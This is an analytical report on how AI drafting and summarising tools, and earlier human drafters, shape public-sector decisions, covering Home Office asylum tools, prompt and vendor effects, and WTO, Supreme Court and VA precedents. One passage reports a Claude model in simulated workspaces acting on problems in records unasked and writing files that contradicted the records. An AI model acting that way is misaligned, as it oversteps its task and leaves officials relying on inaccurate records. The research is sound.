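This comes to 0.51 when p is 0.9, 1.61 when p is 0.99 and 2.76 when p is 0.999. A model's advice is therefore much harder to change when it nearly always gives the same advice than when it usually does. If the developer's training allows less movement than the formula requires, no prompt will be enough. Outsiders can't observe that limit directly, so Park infers it from how models behave under pressure.

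The test used 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either keep producing and monitor the levels or stop and find the source. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times with no added pressure and 50 times under each of three pressures towards the less cautious option: duties to shareholders, competition from rivals and looming bankruptcy. The test included two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before Meta trained it to follow instructions and behave in approved ways, and one from after. The averages below cover only the dilemmas in which a model favoured the cautious option without added pressure.

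| Model | Dilemmas where it first favoured caution | Cautious answers, neutral prompt | Cautious answers, under pressure | Recommendations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before this training | 10 of 20 | 58% | 43% | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after it | 19 of 20 | 92% | 82% | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 100% | 74% | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 98% | 1 of 60 (2%) |

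Park concludes that developers' training limits what clients can get from a model, and that an organisation's choice of vendor partly determines which trade-offs it can still make. Of the two commercial models, GPT-5 mini reversed its advice in 78 per cent of the tests where third parties' interests were at stake, and Claude Haiku in 11 per cent. Neither reversed its advice on physical safety or honesty.

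However, the reversal rate exaggerates the effect of training on flexibility, because it also depends on where a model starts. The untrained Llama started close to an even split between the two answers, so a fall of 15 points was often enough to reverse its decision. GPT-5 mini fell by 26 points but started from 100 per cent, so it reversed less often. Measured by how far its answers moved, GPT-5 mini was the more flexible of the two.

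These tests also don't show that better prompting can't solve the problem. Park deliberately kept the prompts simple to bring out each model's default behaviour. A prompt that mentions looming bankruptcy gives the model a reason to take a risk without instructing it to. A benefits agency would write something closer to "The regulations say that a relative's account counts as evidence. Apply them." The experiment doesn't show whether the effects of a developer's training would persist under such an instruction. It also doesn't cover organisations that run a model on their own machines and can retrain it.

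A second experiment in the same study is harder to dismiss, because its result doesn't depend on crossing a threshold. The two versions of Llama ranked five groups by priority in eight business decisions, such as where to cut costs. Llama put shareholders first in 69 per cent of answers before the training and 28 per cent afterwards, while the share putting customers first rose from 8 to 42 per cent. It still weighted the groups about as unequally as before, but favoured different ones. No client had asked for this change. If a council's prompt doesn't specify how to weigh a hospital letter against a daughter's email, some similar default from the developer's training will presumably determine how the model weighs them.

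### Wording, roles and past cases

Changes that look trivial can have large effects when a question is open to interpretation. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tests whether language models can judge the ordinary meaning of legal terms by asking them whether a term covers a particular thing. When the researchers replaced a prompt asking for agreement with one containing a negation, the share of "covered" answers shifted by 46 percentage points in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and by 44 points in the version of that model without instruction training. The paper warns of "prompt shopping", in which someone keeps rewording a question until the model gives the answer they want.

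The role a prompt assigns to a model can matter even more. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) reports on simulated medical teams in which one AI agent chairs the discussion. On a subset of ten cases, teams recommended operating at once 60 per cent of the time with a neutral chair, 97 per cent with a chair prompted to be autocratic, and 3 per cent with one prompted to be avoidant. Swapping the underlying model changed the rates by only 3 to 20 percentage points. Ten cases is very few, and the researchers ran the swapped model only once in each condition.

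Kozachek and Srivastava found that model developers had more influence than prompt writers in their simulated public-service workspaces. Under open-ended prompts, results varied more between models than between prompts, and the share of runs in which a model produced a document or set itself a task ranged from zero for one of Google's Gemma models to 90 per cent for Apertus, though much of what Apertus wrote was boilerplate. A newer Claude model, added for a later test, acted on problems in the records in 87 per cent of its runs and wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35 per cent.

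The two results are compatible because each depends on what the researchers chose to compare. The prompts for an autocratic chair and an avoidant one are about as far apart as two prompts can be, and the ten models were similarly varied, ranging from small free ones to commercial products. An agency choosing between two leading models or two sensible prompts would probably see smaller differences. Neither experiment shows whether prompt writers or developers generally have more influence over decisions.

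*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, 2026) shows that the vendor's document search can also change the outcome. The experiment gave a model a written policy, a request for a refund or other payment, and three past cases like those a search tool might retrieve. The requests were close calls that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had both approved and denied across four tries without seeing past cases. Switching only the recorded decisions in the three past cases moved the approval rate by 43 percentage points. When the past cases were near-copies of some other request, the effect shrank to 9 percentage points.

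The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. In the test with near-copies, past cases whose facts supported approval lowered the approval rate by 22 points compared with past cases whose facts supported denial, perhaps because the new request looked weak beside them. A vendor who adds past cases to make drafts more consistent may therefore change the drafts in ways that are hard to predict. The officials who decided the past cases also have some influence over the drafts. If an office spent years wrongly refusing a certain type of claim, a tool that retrieves those refusals is likely to propose more of them.

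The 43-point figure applies only to close calls. If one in ten of an agency's cases were that close and the rest stayed the same, the overall approval rate in the drafts would shift by 4.3 points, or 4,300 cases in 100,000.

Some evidence suggests that outcomes in clear-cut cases are stable. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) includes immigration questions with a definite rule, such as whether a person applied for asylum within 365 days. Emotional stories irrelevant to the rule shifted the outcomes of eight models by an average of 0.8 points, and did not shift them at all in the questions about the asylum deadline. This is only indirect support, because the stories were part of the case and not a designer's choice, but it fits the other results. Designers seem to have the most influence over drafts where the law leaves the official the most discretion, as with Mrs Hale and the word "reliably".

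Many choices in a prompt have not been tested this way. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of American consumers' complaints about financial firms, the prompt included the statement that about 66 per cent of past complaints had led to no action and 3 per cent to a payment. The firms had reported these figures themselves, and nobody had ruled on whether a remedy was due. Such a statement could well make a model less likely to propose a payment, and the study limits its results to prompts that contain it. A prompt writer in a benefits office could easily add last year's refusal rate as background.

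### Whether the differences reach the signature

None of these experiments followed a draft to a signed decision. Rickman expects a social worker's visit to partly correct the first impression a summary leaves, but thinks it optimistic to assume the visit would remove the whole effect. His experiment included no social workers, so it doesn't show how many women would have received less care.

One large field experiment tested whether the choice of model affected final decisions, although it used scores instead of drafts. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied a selective American university's 2021–22 admissions round, in which officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications. The researchers trained two equally accurate models on slightly different past data and chose at random which model's score the officers saw.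 The models gave different scores to more than 70 per cent of applicants. But showing officers the higher score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average, even when the models disagreed widely.

So a change of model can alter most of what officials see while changing almost none of their decisions. Lee and colleagues don't claim this holds everywhere. They cite research on sentencing in Virginia, where higher risk scores did lead judges to give longer sentences, although the judges were often lenient with young defendants the tool had rated high-risk.

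A score is also easier to set aside than a draft. The admissions officers had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the score was only a rough signal of which applications deserved early attention. A busy approver may read only the one-page summary of a forty-page file, and if she signs the draft, its words become the reasons for her decision.

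## Drafting and summarising tools that governments already use

Since 27 April 2026, officials who decide asylum claims in Britain have had a tool that condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short summary. The summary doesn't propose an outcome, and officials still have to judge whether the claimant would be in danger at home, but it may well be the first account of the claim they read. Most of what outsiders know about the tool comes from a trial the Home Office ran in 2024 and from answers that campaigners, MPs and an inspector have since obtained from the department.

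### The Home Office's two tools

The summary tool, officially Asylum Case Summarisation, is one of two tools; the other is Asylum Policy Search, a chat interface for questions about conditions in a claimant's country. The search tool finds and summarises passages from the Home Office's country policy notes and country information requests. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that the policy notes are already summaries, so a caseworker who relies on the search tool reads a summary of a summary.

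OpenAI trained the model behind both tools, and Microsoft's cloud service runs it. Open Rights Group names the contractor as Methods Analytics, while Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* describes the summary tool as the Home Office's own work. Both may be right, since a department can build software jointly with a contractor, but it is unclear whose staff wrote the prompt. According to Illingworth, no published government document names the model. Open Rights Group's paper of January 2026 calls it GPT-4, and its later briefings call it GPT-4o. The difference may only be loose naming, but if the Home Office switched models after the trial, the trial results don't measure how the current model performs.

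The Home Office says that the summary tool does not learn or change as people use it. Open Rights Group replies that Microsoft regularly updates and replaces the models on its platform, so the summaries could change without the department's knowledge. Both statements can be true, because a tool that does not learn from its users will still produce different summaries once its supplier replaces the model. Open Rights Group also suspects that caseworkers' edits could indirectly shape later prompts. If that happened, it would give the approvers some influence over the drafts rather than reduce their control.

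### What the 2024 pilots measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes small pilots in which some caseworkers used a tool and others in the same units did not.

| | Summary tool | Search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
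| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes reviewing the transcript | 37 minutes finding country information |
| Survey responses the Home Office used | 26 | 39 |
| Interviews with users | 11 | 10 |

The 23 minutes were a saving of 32 per cent, which implies that caseworkers spent about 72 minutes on a transcript without the tool and 49 with it. Reviewers scored a sample of decisions from each group using Calibre, the department's quality assurance system. A similar proportion passed in both groups, and the reviewers blamed none of the failures on the tool. None of the 11 people interviewed about the summaries felt that a summary had influenced their decision, or that it could.

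The finding on decision quality appears to support the view that officials stay in charge, but it applies to summaries that had already been screened. Before the caseworkers saw any, technical specialists read them all and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or had information missing. Caseworkers now receive summaries unscreened, apart from a small sample that specialists check, so the pilot tested a safer arrangement than the one the Home Office later adopted.

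The samples were also too small to reveal anything but a large effect. If about half of all claims succeed, a gap of up to 11 percentage points between a group of 334 cases and a group of 95 could easily be due to chance. The Home Office reported a comparison of outcomes only for the most common nationality, which made its own test even weaker, and it acknowledged that it could not fully test the other nationalities. The test could not have detected a change of model that altered 4 per cent of decisions. Even a larger effect could leave grant rates equal if the summaries turned some refusals into grants and about as many grants into refusals.

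Much of the remaining evidence was self-reported by caseworkers, who logged their own cases. In the second phase, only 6 of the 45 users answered the survey, and the Home Office left their answers out. Critics of the tool often cite the finding that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but this figure is based on 26 responses, so it represents about six people and is weak evidence for either side.

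The interviews are even weaker evidence about influence. In experiments, a draft pulls its reviewer's judgement towards it. A caseworker can report that a summary annoyed her or saved her time, but not how it affected her by leaving out a fact that she never noticed. The Calibre reviewers had a similar difficulty. If a decision ignored an important part of the interview, they could see that the caseworker had overlooked it, but they would have had to open the summary as well to find out why.

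### Twenty-three minutes less with the transcript

Ministers say that the tool saves 23 minutes and that caseworkers still read every document. Illingworth thinks these claims conflict, because caseworkers used to spend those minutes on the transcript and save them only to the extent that they read the summary instead.

That is probably too strict. Someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster and just as carefully, and users told the Home Office that the summary worked as a refresher. Many of them had probably conducted the interview themselves. When the borders inspectorate surveyed asylum caseworkers in July 2025, 184 of 252 said that their unit always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the official who interviews a claimant also decides the claim. Such an official can check the summary against her own memory of the interview, so she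 is already informed, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, before the draft arrives.

Some claims, however, pass to an official who did not hear them. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, reports that 882 caseworkers left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42 per cent, typically after about 11 months in the job. Someone presumably inherited their unfinished cases. An official who has never met the claimant has only the written record to go on, and the summary is the shortest part of it. The pilots did not separate officials who had met the claimant from those who had not, though the latter are far more likely to overlook a missing fact.

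The designers made checking slower for both by not showing where in the transcript each statement in the summary came from. The Home Office calls this "a conscious decision of the tool designers" to keep the pilot technically simple. Some users said that they saved very little time as a result, and only 42 per cent of those surveyed thought the summary gave them the right amount of information. The designers do not seem to have intended this to influence asylum claims, but a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search up to 50 pages for its source, so more doubtful sentences would probably have gone uncorrected. This is the clearest documented case of designers determining how much work checking takes.

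Designers can also make a choice that protects the approver. The Home Office deliberately limited what the search tool could do, so that caseworkers would have to open the full country note before deciding. Users said that the tool gave sufficient information and references for 82 per cent of their queries, though one caseworker complained that it had failed to give references.

### After the pilots

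All asylum units had the search tool by July 2025. Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, examined asylum casework in the second half of that year and found that the tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied". In the inspectorate's survey, 95 of the 252 caseworkers had used it. Of the 138 who gave an opinion on the AI tools they had tried, 72 agreed that the information was accurate and relevant. On productivity, 55 of 137 agreed that the tools had helped, fewer than the 37 minutes saved in the pilot would suggest, although the question covered all AI tools, not just the search tool.

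The Home Office had never approved some of those tools. Thirty-eight caseworkers said they had used other AI tools, and inspectors found evidence that staff had broken the rules by using Copilot and ChatGPT in decision letters and interviews. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. Unapproved use reverses the usual worry about designers gaining authority, because an official who types her own instructions into ChatGPT writes the prompt herself. She has more say over the draft than a colleague with the official tool. But the agency may have no record that a model was involved, and without one it could not trace a fault in the letter back to the model.

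The inspection also describes the conditions in which caseworkers now receive the summaries. About 84 per cent of those surveyed believed that senior managers put quantity first, and 12 out of 252 thought the targets were set at the right level. In Aghion and Tirole's model, overloaded approvers like these check least.

Many decisions were also poor before the summary tool went live. In the year to October 2025, inspectors calculated that 54 per cent of sampled decisions were satisfactory, 40 per cent had serious flaws but probably the right outcome, and 6 per cent were probably wrong. Because this standard was low, finding that the tool made no difference to it is a modest result. It also means that the summary did not cause every poor decision on a summarised claim.

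National figures do not show that the summaries have sped up asylum decisions since April 2026. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the average number of initial decisions per month was about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29 per cent longer. Staffing and the mix of claims also affect these figures, so they can't show that the tool slowed decisions down.

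### Two hundred and three summaries

After the launch, specialists inside the Home Office checked a sample of 203 summaries. Illingworth, who read one of the department's disclosures, reports that 139 passed and 45 failed. Any summary that failed or that a checker flagged went to a second review, so the other 19 were most likely flagged without having failed. If so, 64 summaries were due a second review. Results are known for 56, of which 30 failed again, and the other eight may still have been awaiting review.

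The failure rate is 22 per cent at the first review. If the second review overrides the first, the rate is 15 per cent, or 19 per cent if all eight outstanding summaries also failed. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* compares these results with the pilot's 9 per cent and concludes that errors have risen.

The comparison is inexact because the Home Office changed what counts as a failure. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or had information missing. The new marking form has five criteria, but a summary can fail on only two: whether it is useful for getting to know the case, and whether it is factually consistent with the interview. Checkers also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a bad relevance score can't fail the summary. A summary that omitted a claimant's arrest could therefore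 pass, unless the checker judged it "not useful". By the pilot's standard, the failure rate could be higher than 22 per cent.

The main fault in the women's summaries in Rickman's experiment was omission, so a checker using the Home Office's form could have passed most of them. The people who wrote the form determine which faults anyone will feel obliged to fix, though they are not among the three groups of system designers.

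The sample is also tiny. Open Rights Group puts it at 0.3 per cent of all summaries, based on roughly 70,000 cases over four months. The tool went live only at the end of April, so three months and 0.4 per cent may be more accurate. Both figures are estimates because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. By comparison, the Home Office's routine quality checks are meant to cover 2 per cent of asylum decisions.

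In April the minister told Parliament that specialists were still testing the search tool. By August, his successor had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office has responded to critics by saying that trained caseworkers make the decisions. Alex Norris was the minister for border security and asylum when the summary tool went live. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) said that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence specific to the claimant. He added that routine quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered every document.

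This settles who has formal authority. The duty to read the evidence goes further by giving the full transcript to the approver, who can overrule the summary from her own knowledge. But Mrs Hale's approver had the same power. The important question is how often officials use it, and the monthly quality check doesn't cover the summaries. Open Rights Group adds that caseworkers have no duty to compare a summary with its source, so one who reads both and doesn't notice a difference has broken no rule.

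The claim that caseworkers were trained is also disputed. In an earlier answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister said that every caseworker had received comprehensive training on the search tool before its launch. Open Rights Group found that the minister had cited a general "AI for all" course without giving details of its content or length, and that official accounts of the training contradicted one another.

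Because the department keeps the prompt secret, nobody outside can tell whether the prompt writers asked for "the main events" or for "every event that might support the claim". This choice is much like the one between confirmed and suggested needs in Mrs Hale's case. Open Rights Group reports that the department has released its data protection assessments only with parts blacked out. Neither tool is on the government's public register of algorithms. According to Illingworth, other public bodies, including the courts, prosecutors and school inspectors, have listed their summarising software. The Home Office says it is filling in its entries retrospectively.

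Although claimants know best what a summary should contain, they are the least able to correct it. They can ask for changes to the record of their interview, but they can't see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them that a model wrote one. Partly for this reason, lawyers instructed by Open Rights Group consider the tools probably unlawful.

### Software that checks a person's draft

At the United States Social Security Administration, people draft decisions on disability benefits and AI checks the drafts. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes the program, called Insight, which looks for about 30 kinds of quality problem.

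The agency has good reason to want such a check. About 1,500 judges hear disability appeals, a successful claimant receives around $270,000 over a lifetime, and researchers have found wide differences between judges since the 1970s. Each decision has to follow five steps, from whether the claimant is working to whether she could do any other job. When the agency's appeals office analysed past errors, it found that nearly all were inadvertent. Judges and staff had probably developed shortcuts that skipped part of the required reasoning but usually reached an acceptable result.

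This kind of checker gives its designers much less influence than a tool that drafts decisions. The adjudicator writes her draft before the software flags anything, so she doesn't start from the machine's version of the facts. If she ignores a flag, her own text stands, whereas neglecting to revise a model's draft would leave the machine's text in place. The designers mainly influence which errors get noticed. Adjudicators may come to take more care over the 30 problems on the list than over problems it omits.

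These designers also worked inside the agency. The appeals office started without a budget, borrowed one data scientist and recruited lawyers who had worked with data. Glaze and colleagues call this "stealth innovation". The office's staff found that many policies were too vague for software to apply, so they proposed clearer ones and made hundreds of changes to the manual on hearings and appeals. Programmers at the Dutch student grant agency had faced the same problem and decided in code what the vague rules meant. Writing an interpretation into the manual also makes policy, but judges can read the manual and object.

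### A model that reads child-welfare notes

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes a research project with a large Canadian child-welfare agency, which suspected that some families stayed under its supervision longer than they needed to. The project used the agency's real records but was not a tool in daily use.

When a family enters long-term supervision, the caseworker and the family agree on a plan with goals, such as the parents learning to settle conflicts without violence. The caseworker then writes notes on every visit and call, and after a year or two it can be hard to find the ones that show progress. The researchers had Llama 3.1 pick out the notes that were relevant to a plan's goals, labelled the notes by hand to see how well it had done, and then used the model to identify themes in the notes.

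The method could flag progress or departures from the plan, and so remind caseworkers of gaps in their work. It missed the developments in a case that take a social worker's training to recognise, which were the ones practitioners wanted help with. Moon and colleagues conclude that language models cannot and should not replace front-line judgement.

So the model was weakest where caseworkers have the most discretion. If they came to rely on its selection, the notes they missed would tend to be the ones that called for judgement. The study did not test how caseworkers responded to the model, so it is unknown whether this would change what happened to a family. A tool for finding families who have stayed too long will presumably draw more attention to cases that are ready to close than to those that might close too soon. The agency's managers chose that purpose, not Meta, which developed Llama,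 or any vendor.

The researchers ran the model locally because privacy concerns prevented them from sending the agency's notes to an outside service. A model on an agency's own machines also stays the same until somebody there replaces it, which the Home Office can't assume about a model on Microsoft's platform.

### Corrections that nobody counts

None of these records contains a survival rate. The Home Office pilots compared having a summary with not having one, but did not compare different models or prompts. The later checks graded summaries but did not track them through to a decision.

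The nearest thing to a record of corrections is the inbox where caseworkers can report a bad summary. Illingworth found that it had received seven reports in four months. As a count of bad summaries, seven is hard to reconcile with the specialists' results. He cites a rate of about 17,500 cases a month. If each case produced a summary and 15 to 22 per cent of summaries failed, caseworkers would have received some 8,000 to 12,000 poor summaries in three months. Even if only one case in ten produced a summary, the total would be around 800 to 1,200.

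The silence has several possible explanations. Caseworkers may have spotted the faults, relied on the transcript and not bothered to write in, or they may have stopped reading the summaries. In either case, few of the faults would have reached decisions, and the officials would be firmly in control. But if caseworkers did not notice the faults, many could have reached decisions. The seven emails are consistent with all three explanations. Officials who conducted the interview themselves probably catch many faults, and those who inherit a case under pressure to meet targets probably catch fewer, but this is a judgement based on working conditions, not a measurement.

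Older scoring systems show that even a proper log of overrides can be misleading. Moon and colleagues cite studies of child-welfare agencies that used software to score the risk to a child. Caseworkers knew the software's limits and sometimes overrode a recommendation they thought was wrong. They also sometimes changed the information they entered until the software produced a score they could accept. The log would show these as cases where the caseworker accepted the recommendation, even though they had overruled the software.

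Ministers have told Parliament that the Home Office logs every question caseworkers put to the search tool and that auditors can inspect the log. The department could put the same questions to a new model before adopting it and see which answers change. For the summaries, it would also need to keep each version of the text with the name of the model and the prompt that produced it, and link these records to the outcome of the claim.

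Appeals reveal some mistakes. Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful* cites an analysis by the Refugee Council, a charity, which found that judges allowed 36 per cent of the asylum appeals they decided. Those figures predate the summary tool's launch. Social Security records why its appeals body and the courts send cases back, and uses the pattern to find the policies that cause most errors. Tuckett found that the Home Office had been unable to give its asylum units data on appeal outcomes since it changed its casework system, and that a repair was due by the end of 2025. Even after the repair, a judge who hears about an arrest that the caseworker overlooked will not know whether the summary had left it out. Claimants also appeal only refusals, so no claimant would ask a judge to review a case in which a summary led an official to grant a weak claim.

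## Decisions drafted by staff and signed by someone else

Officials signed text written by colleagues long before language models existed, as proponents of the opposing view point out, but that does not show that they controlled what they signed. Researchers and auditors have examined whether officials had that control in trade disputes, at the US Supreme Court and in veterans' benefits, with different results.

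### Who writes trade rulings

When one government accuses another of breaking the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel of three people hears the case. Panellists work part-time, and many are current or former trade diplomats. Lawyers from the WTO's permanent staff, the Secretariat, assist them.

In *WTO Rulings and the Veil of Anonymity*, Pauwelyn and Pelc used stylometry, which identifies authors by their writing habits, to find out who writes WTO rulings. Their data cover only 1995 to 2005, the WTO's first ten years, because the WTO stopped naming the staff on each case after that. They analyzed only the legal reasoning in each ruling.

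Pauwelyn and Pelc first compared the rulings with one another, scoring each pair from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Rulings tended to be more alike if they shared a panellist or a staff member, but a shared staff member raised the similarity about three times as much. Once they allowed for the subject of the dispute, only a shared staff member still made a detectable difference.

They then compared rulings from 23 disputes with academic articles that the panellists and staff had published under their own names. They ran four versions of this test, using different strings of words or characters. Of the 69 results clear enough to identify an author, 62 pointed to staff and 7 to panellists. Each ruling can count up to four times, so these results cover far fewer than 69 rulings. But the method rarely identified the wrong person. When Pauwelyn and Pelc tried it on rulings that the candidates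 had not worked on, it identified them as authors in 1.4 per cent of 1,248 tests.

*Are the Fingerprints of WTO Staff on Panel Rulings a Problem?*, a reply in the *European Journal of International Law*, objects that style does not show who decided the substance. Panellists could decide every issue in a meeting and then tell a lawyer what to write. This seems right. The same test would find a model's style in every letter from Mrs Hale's council, even if social workers had decided each case before the model wrote anything.

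Pauwelyn and Pelc accept that panellists have the final say, but doubt that anyone can fully separate writing from deciding. They quote the legal scholar Zachary Douglas, who calls writing "the ultimate safeguard of intellectual control over the decision-making process". Their better evidence that staff influence the substance of rulings is the issues paper, which staff send to panellists before the panel first meets to discuss a case. It sets out the facts, the arguments, the questions to decide and the past rulings that seem relevant. Pauwelyn and Pelc's companion article, *Who Guards the “Guardians of the System”?*, adds that staff draft the questions panellists ask at hearings and take part in their private discussions. The issues paper does not bind the panellists, but it gives them their starting point, much as the Home Office's summary may do for a caseworker. Pauwelyn and Pelc did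 not test whether a different issues paper would have led to a different ruling.

Marceau and Venkataraman (2022), in *Unmasking the Phantom of the Opera*, think that Pauwelyn and Pelc overstate the staff's power. Marceau has worked for the Secretariat. According to the essay, staff lawyers must follow a panel's instructions even when they disagree, and their influence varies with what each panel needs. When the Secretariat was short of lawyers, it suggested proceeding with several disputes without staff help, but the governments preferred to wait. The governments evidently valued the help, though this doesn't show whether the staff or the panels were deciding the cases.

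The governments had created this arrangement themselves. In 1981, under the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, a ruling on Spanish soybean oil contained such plain legal mistakes that the member governments rejected it. They kept the panellists who judged disputes, diplomats sensitive to governments' interests, and hired lawyers to assist rather than replace them. The legal staff grew from three in the 1980s to 90 in 2018. Their first director recalled that people came to accept the lawyers "first as unavoidable, then as useful, and, finally, as indispensable". Pauwelyn and Pelc conclude that the staff are agents of the governments more than of the panellists. If so, some control passed from the panellists to the governments that had arranged the drafting, at least at first.

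### The Supreme Court's law clerks

Justices of the US Supreme Court each hire about four law clerks, mostly recent graduates, for a year. The clerks research cases, write memos and, for many justices, write the first drafts of opinions. Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019) asked in *Legal Rasputins?* whether clerks also change how the justices vote, which is a more direct test of real authority than whether they change the writing style of opinions.

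Conservative justices tend to hire conservative clerks, so a justice's votes would match the clerks' politics even if the clerks had no influence. Bonica and colleagues addressed this problem by using the timing of hiring. Justices usually choose their clerks a year or more before the job begins, so the clerks' politics reflect the justice's views at the time of hiring, not any later change. If a justice's votes shift in the year when an unusually conservative group of clerks arrives, and no long-term trend explains the shift, the clerks are a likely cause.

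The researchers measured the clerks' politics by their political donations, which they could find for 72 per cent of the 1,599 clerks, and matched these with 66,209 votes cast by justices between 1960 and 2009. On average, a justice would cast conservative votes about 4 per cent more often with his or her most conservative clerks than with the most liberal ones. For a justice who casts 47 conservative votes in 100, that is about two more. The difference was 12 per cent in closely divided cases, 17 per cent in high-profile ones and 22 per cent in legally significant ones.

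The clerks' politics predicted a justice's votes in the year they served but not in the two years before or after, which supports the view that the clerks influenced the votes. The missing donation records may also make the estimated effect too small. If the clerks without records resembled the others, the true effect would be about twice as large. However, the timing of hiring fits the study's assumptions less well. A survey of former clerks found an average gap of only ten months between hiring and starting work. Bonica and colleagues found effects of similar size when they used only cases argued later in the court's year, but those estimates were less certain.

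They suggest that clerks persuade the justices rather than take over decisions the justices leave to them. A justice who hears a clerk's argument and agrees with it is still making the decision. If justices were handing decisions over, clerks should matter most in minor cases, where a justice has least reason to get involved, but the effect in those cases was close to zero.

This is good but indirect evidence for the opposing view. Bonica and colleagues also compared justices who had clerks write their first drafts with those who did not. The clerks' influence appeared larger where they wrote the drafts, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. The study also measures only political leanings, so it would not detect a clerk who regularly overlooked one kind of evidence for non-political reasons.

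A staff member's draft can persuade officials to change their decision. In a case decided in 1963, Richard Posner, then a clerk and later a well-known judge, misunderstood Justice William Brennan's instructions and wrote an opinion for the side the justices had voted against. The draft convinced Brennan and his colleagues, and they changed their votes.

A Supreme Court justice's position differs from that of an approver in a benefits office. Justices know far more law than their clerks, talk to them every day, and decided an average of 92 cases a year in the 2000s. Clerks can also lobby in person, while a model's draft influences an approver mainly through the facts and arguments it presents. That kind of influence is hard to observe at the Supreme Court and likely to matter more in an office with thousands of files.

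### Signing for 1,000 attorneys

Conditions at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals are closer to those at Mrs Hale's council. A veteran who disagrees with a decision on disability benefits can appeal to the Board, where attorneys draft decisions for judges to sign. The Board had 132 judges at the end of fiscal year 2024 and issued 116,192 decisions that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Board of Veterans' Appeals*. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* puts the number of attorneys at roughly 1,000.

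That works out at 880 decisions per judge, or three to four every working day, on top of hearings. Temporary judges reduce this workload somewhat. If all the attorneys wrote drafts, each would produce only two or three a week. The attorney therefore has far more time to learn the file than the judge who signs, which gives the attorney much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. Attorneys may also know the law better than the judges. The staff union AFGE complains that the Board has hired judges with no experience in veterans' law.

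Each month the Board's reviewers check a random sample of drafts that judges have signed but not yet sent out. Curda (2023) reported on these checks to Congress in *VA Disability Benefits*, written for the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor. In the 2022 fiscal year, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the new appeals system, or 8.1 per cent. They count only mistakes they consider "undebatable", such as failing to address an issue the veteran had raised.

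Reviewers tell the judge about an error, but the judge decides whether to correct it, and the Board does not record what the judge does. Officials told the auditors they were unsure such a record would be useful, because judges have the final say. The judges' formal authority thus becomes a reason not to check who decides in practice. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) had already used the random selection of cases to study the reviews, and found that they did not appreciably reduce appeals or reversals.

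The Board's record looks much worse at the court that hears appeals against it, which sent back all or part of more than 80 per cent of the cases it received between 2019 and 2022. About three quarters of the reasons given for sending cases back concerned inadequate explanations. However, the Board says that veterans appeal fewer than 8 per cent of its decisions, and that most cases go back because the two sides agree to it, without a judge's ruling. It counts only one or two dozen outright reversals a year.

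None of these figures shows how often judges change what attorneys write. An 8.1 per cent error rate after signature might mean that judges had caught most of the mistakes in the drafts, or hardly any. A language model could also improve the figures without improving the outcomes, because its fluent explanations might well reduce the number of cases that come back for poor reasoning.

Elsewhere in the same department, a human signature had become a formality. In July 2024 an informant alleged that a senior employee at the Philadelphia benefits office was "blindly" approving hundreds of decisions a day, according to *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025), a report by the department's inspector general (VA OIG). Hennings (2026), in a law firm's summary of the findings titled *Thousands of VA Disability Decisions Rubber-Stamped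 Without Review*, counts roughly 85,300 claims over about three years, around 19 times the national average. That is more than 110 every working day, or one about every four minutes. Officials have long signed colleagues' work without reading it, and an office can take years to notice.

### Choosing, questioning and replacing the drafter

People who sign human drafts can often choose who writes them. Bonica and colleagues note that Justice Antonin Scalia often hired liberal clerks on purpose, apparently because he valued an opposing view. An official who approves AI drafts rarely has that choice, because the agency buys one tool for everybody. WTO panellists are in a similar position because they can neither appoint nor dismiss their staff, although Marceau and Venkataraman say that the panellists' feedback counts in staff performance reviews.

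An institution can replace its human drafters even when the individual officials who sign their drafts cannot. In 2019 the chair of the WTO's appeals body called for the resignation of its staff director, arguing that he steered the body's members towards his own views. The United States was already blocking appointments to the body, which soon stopped working, and the WTO then disbanded the body's staff. About fifty WTO members set up a substitute system of appeals. Trade Law Daily (2023) reports that the arbitrators in one case under that system took their support staff from outside the two divisions that normally supply lawyers. An agency that uses AI drafts could likewise change its model or vendor, if its contract allows.

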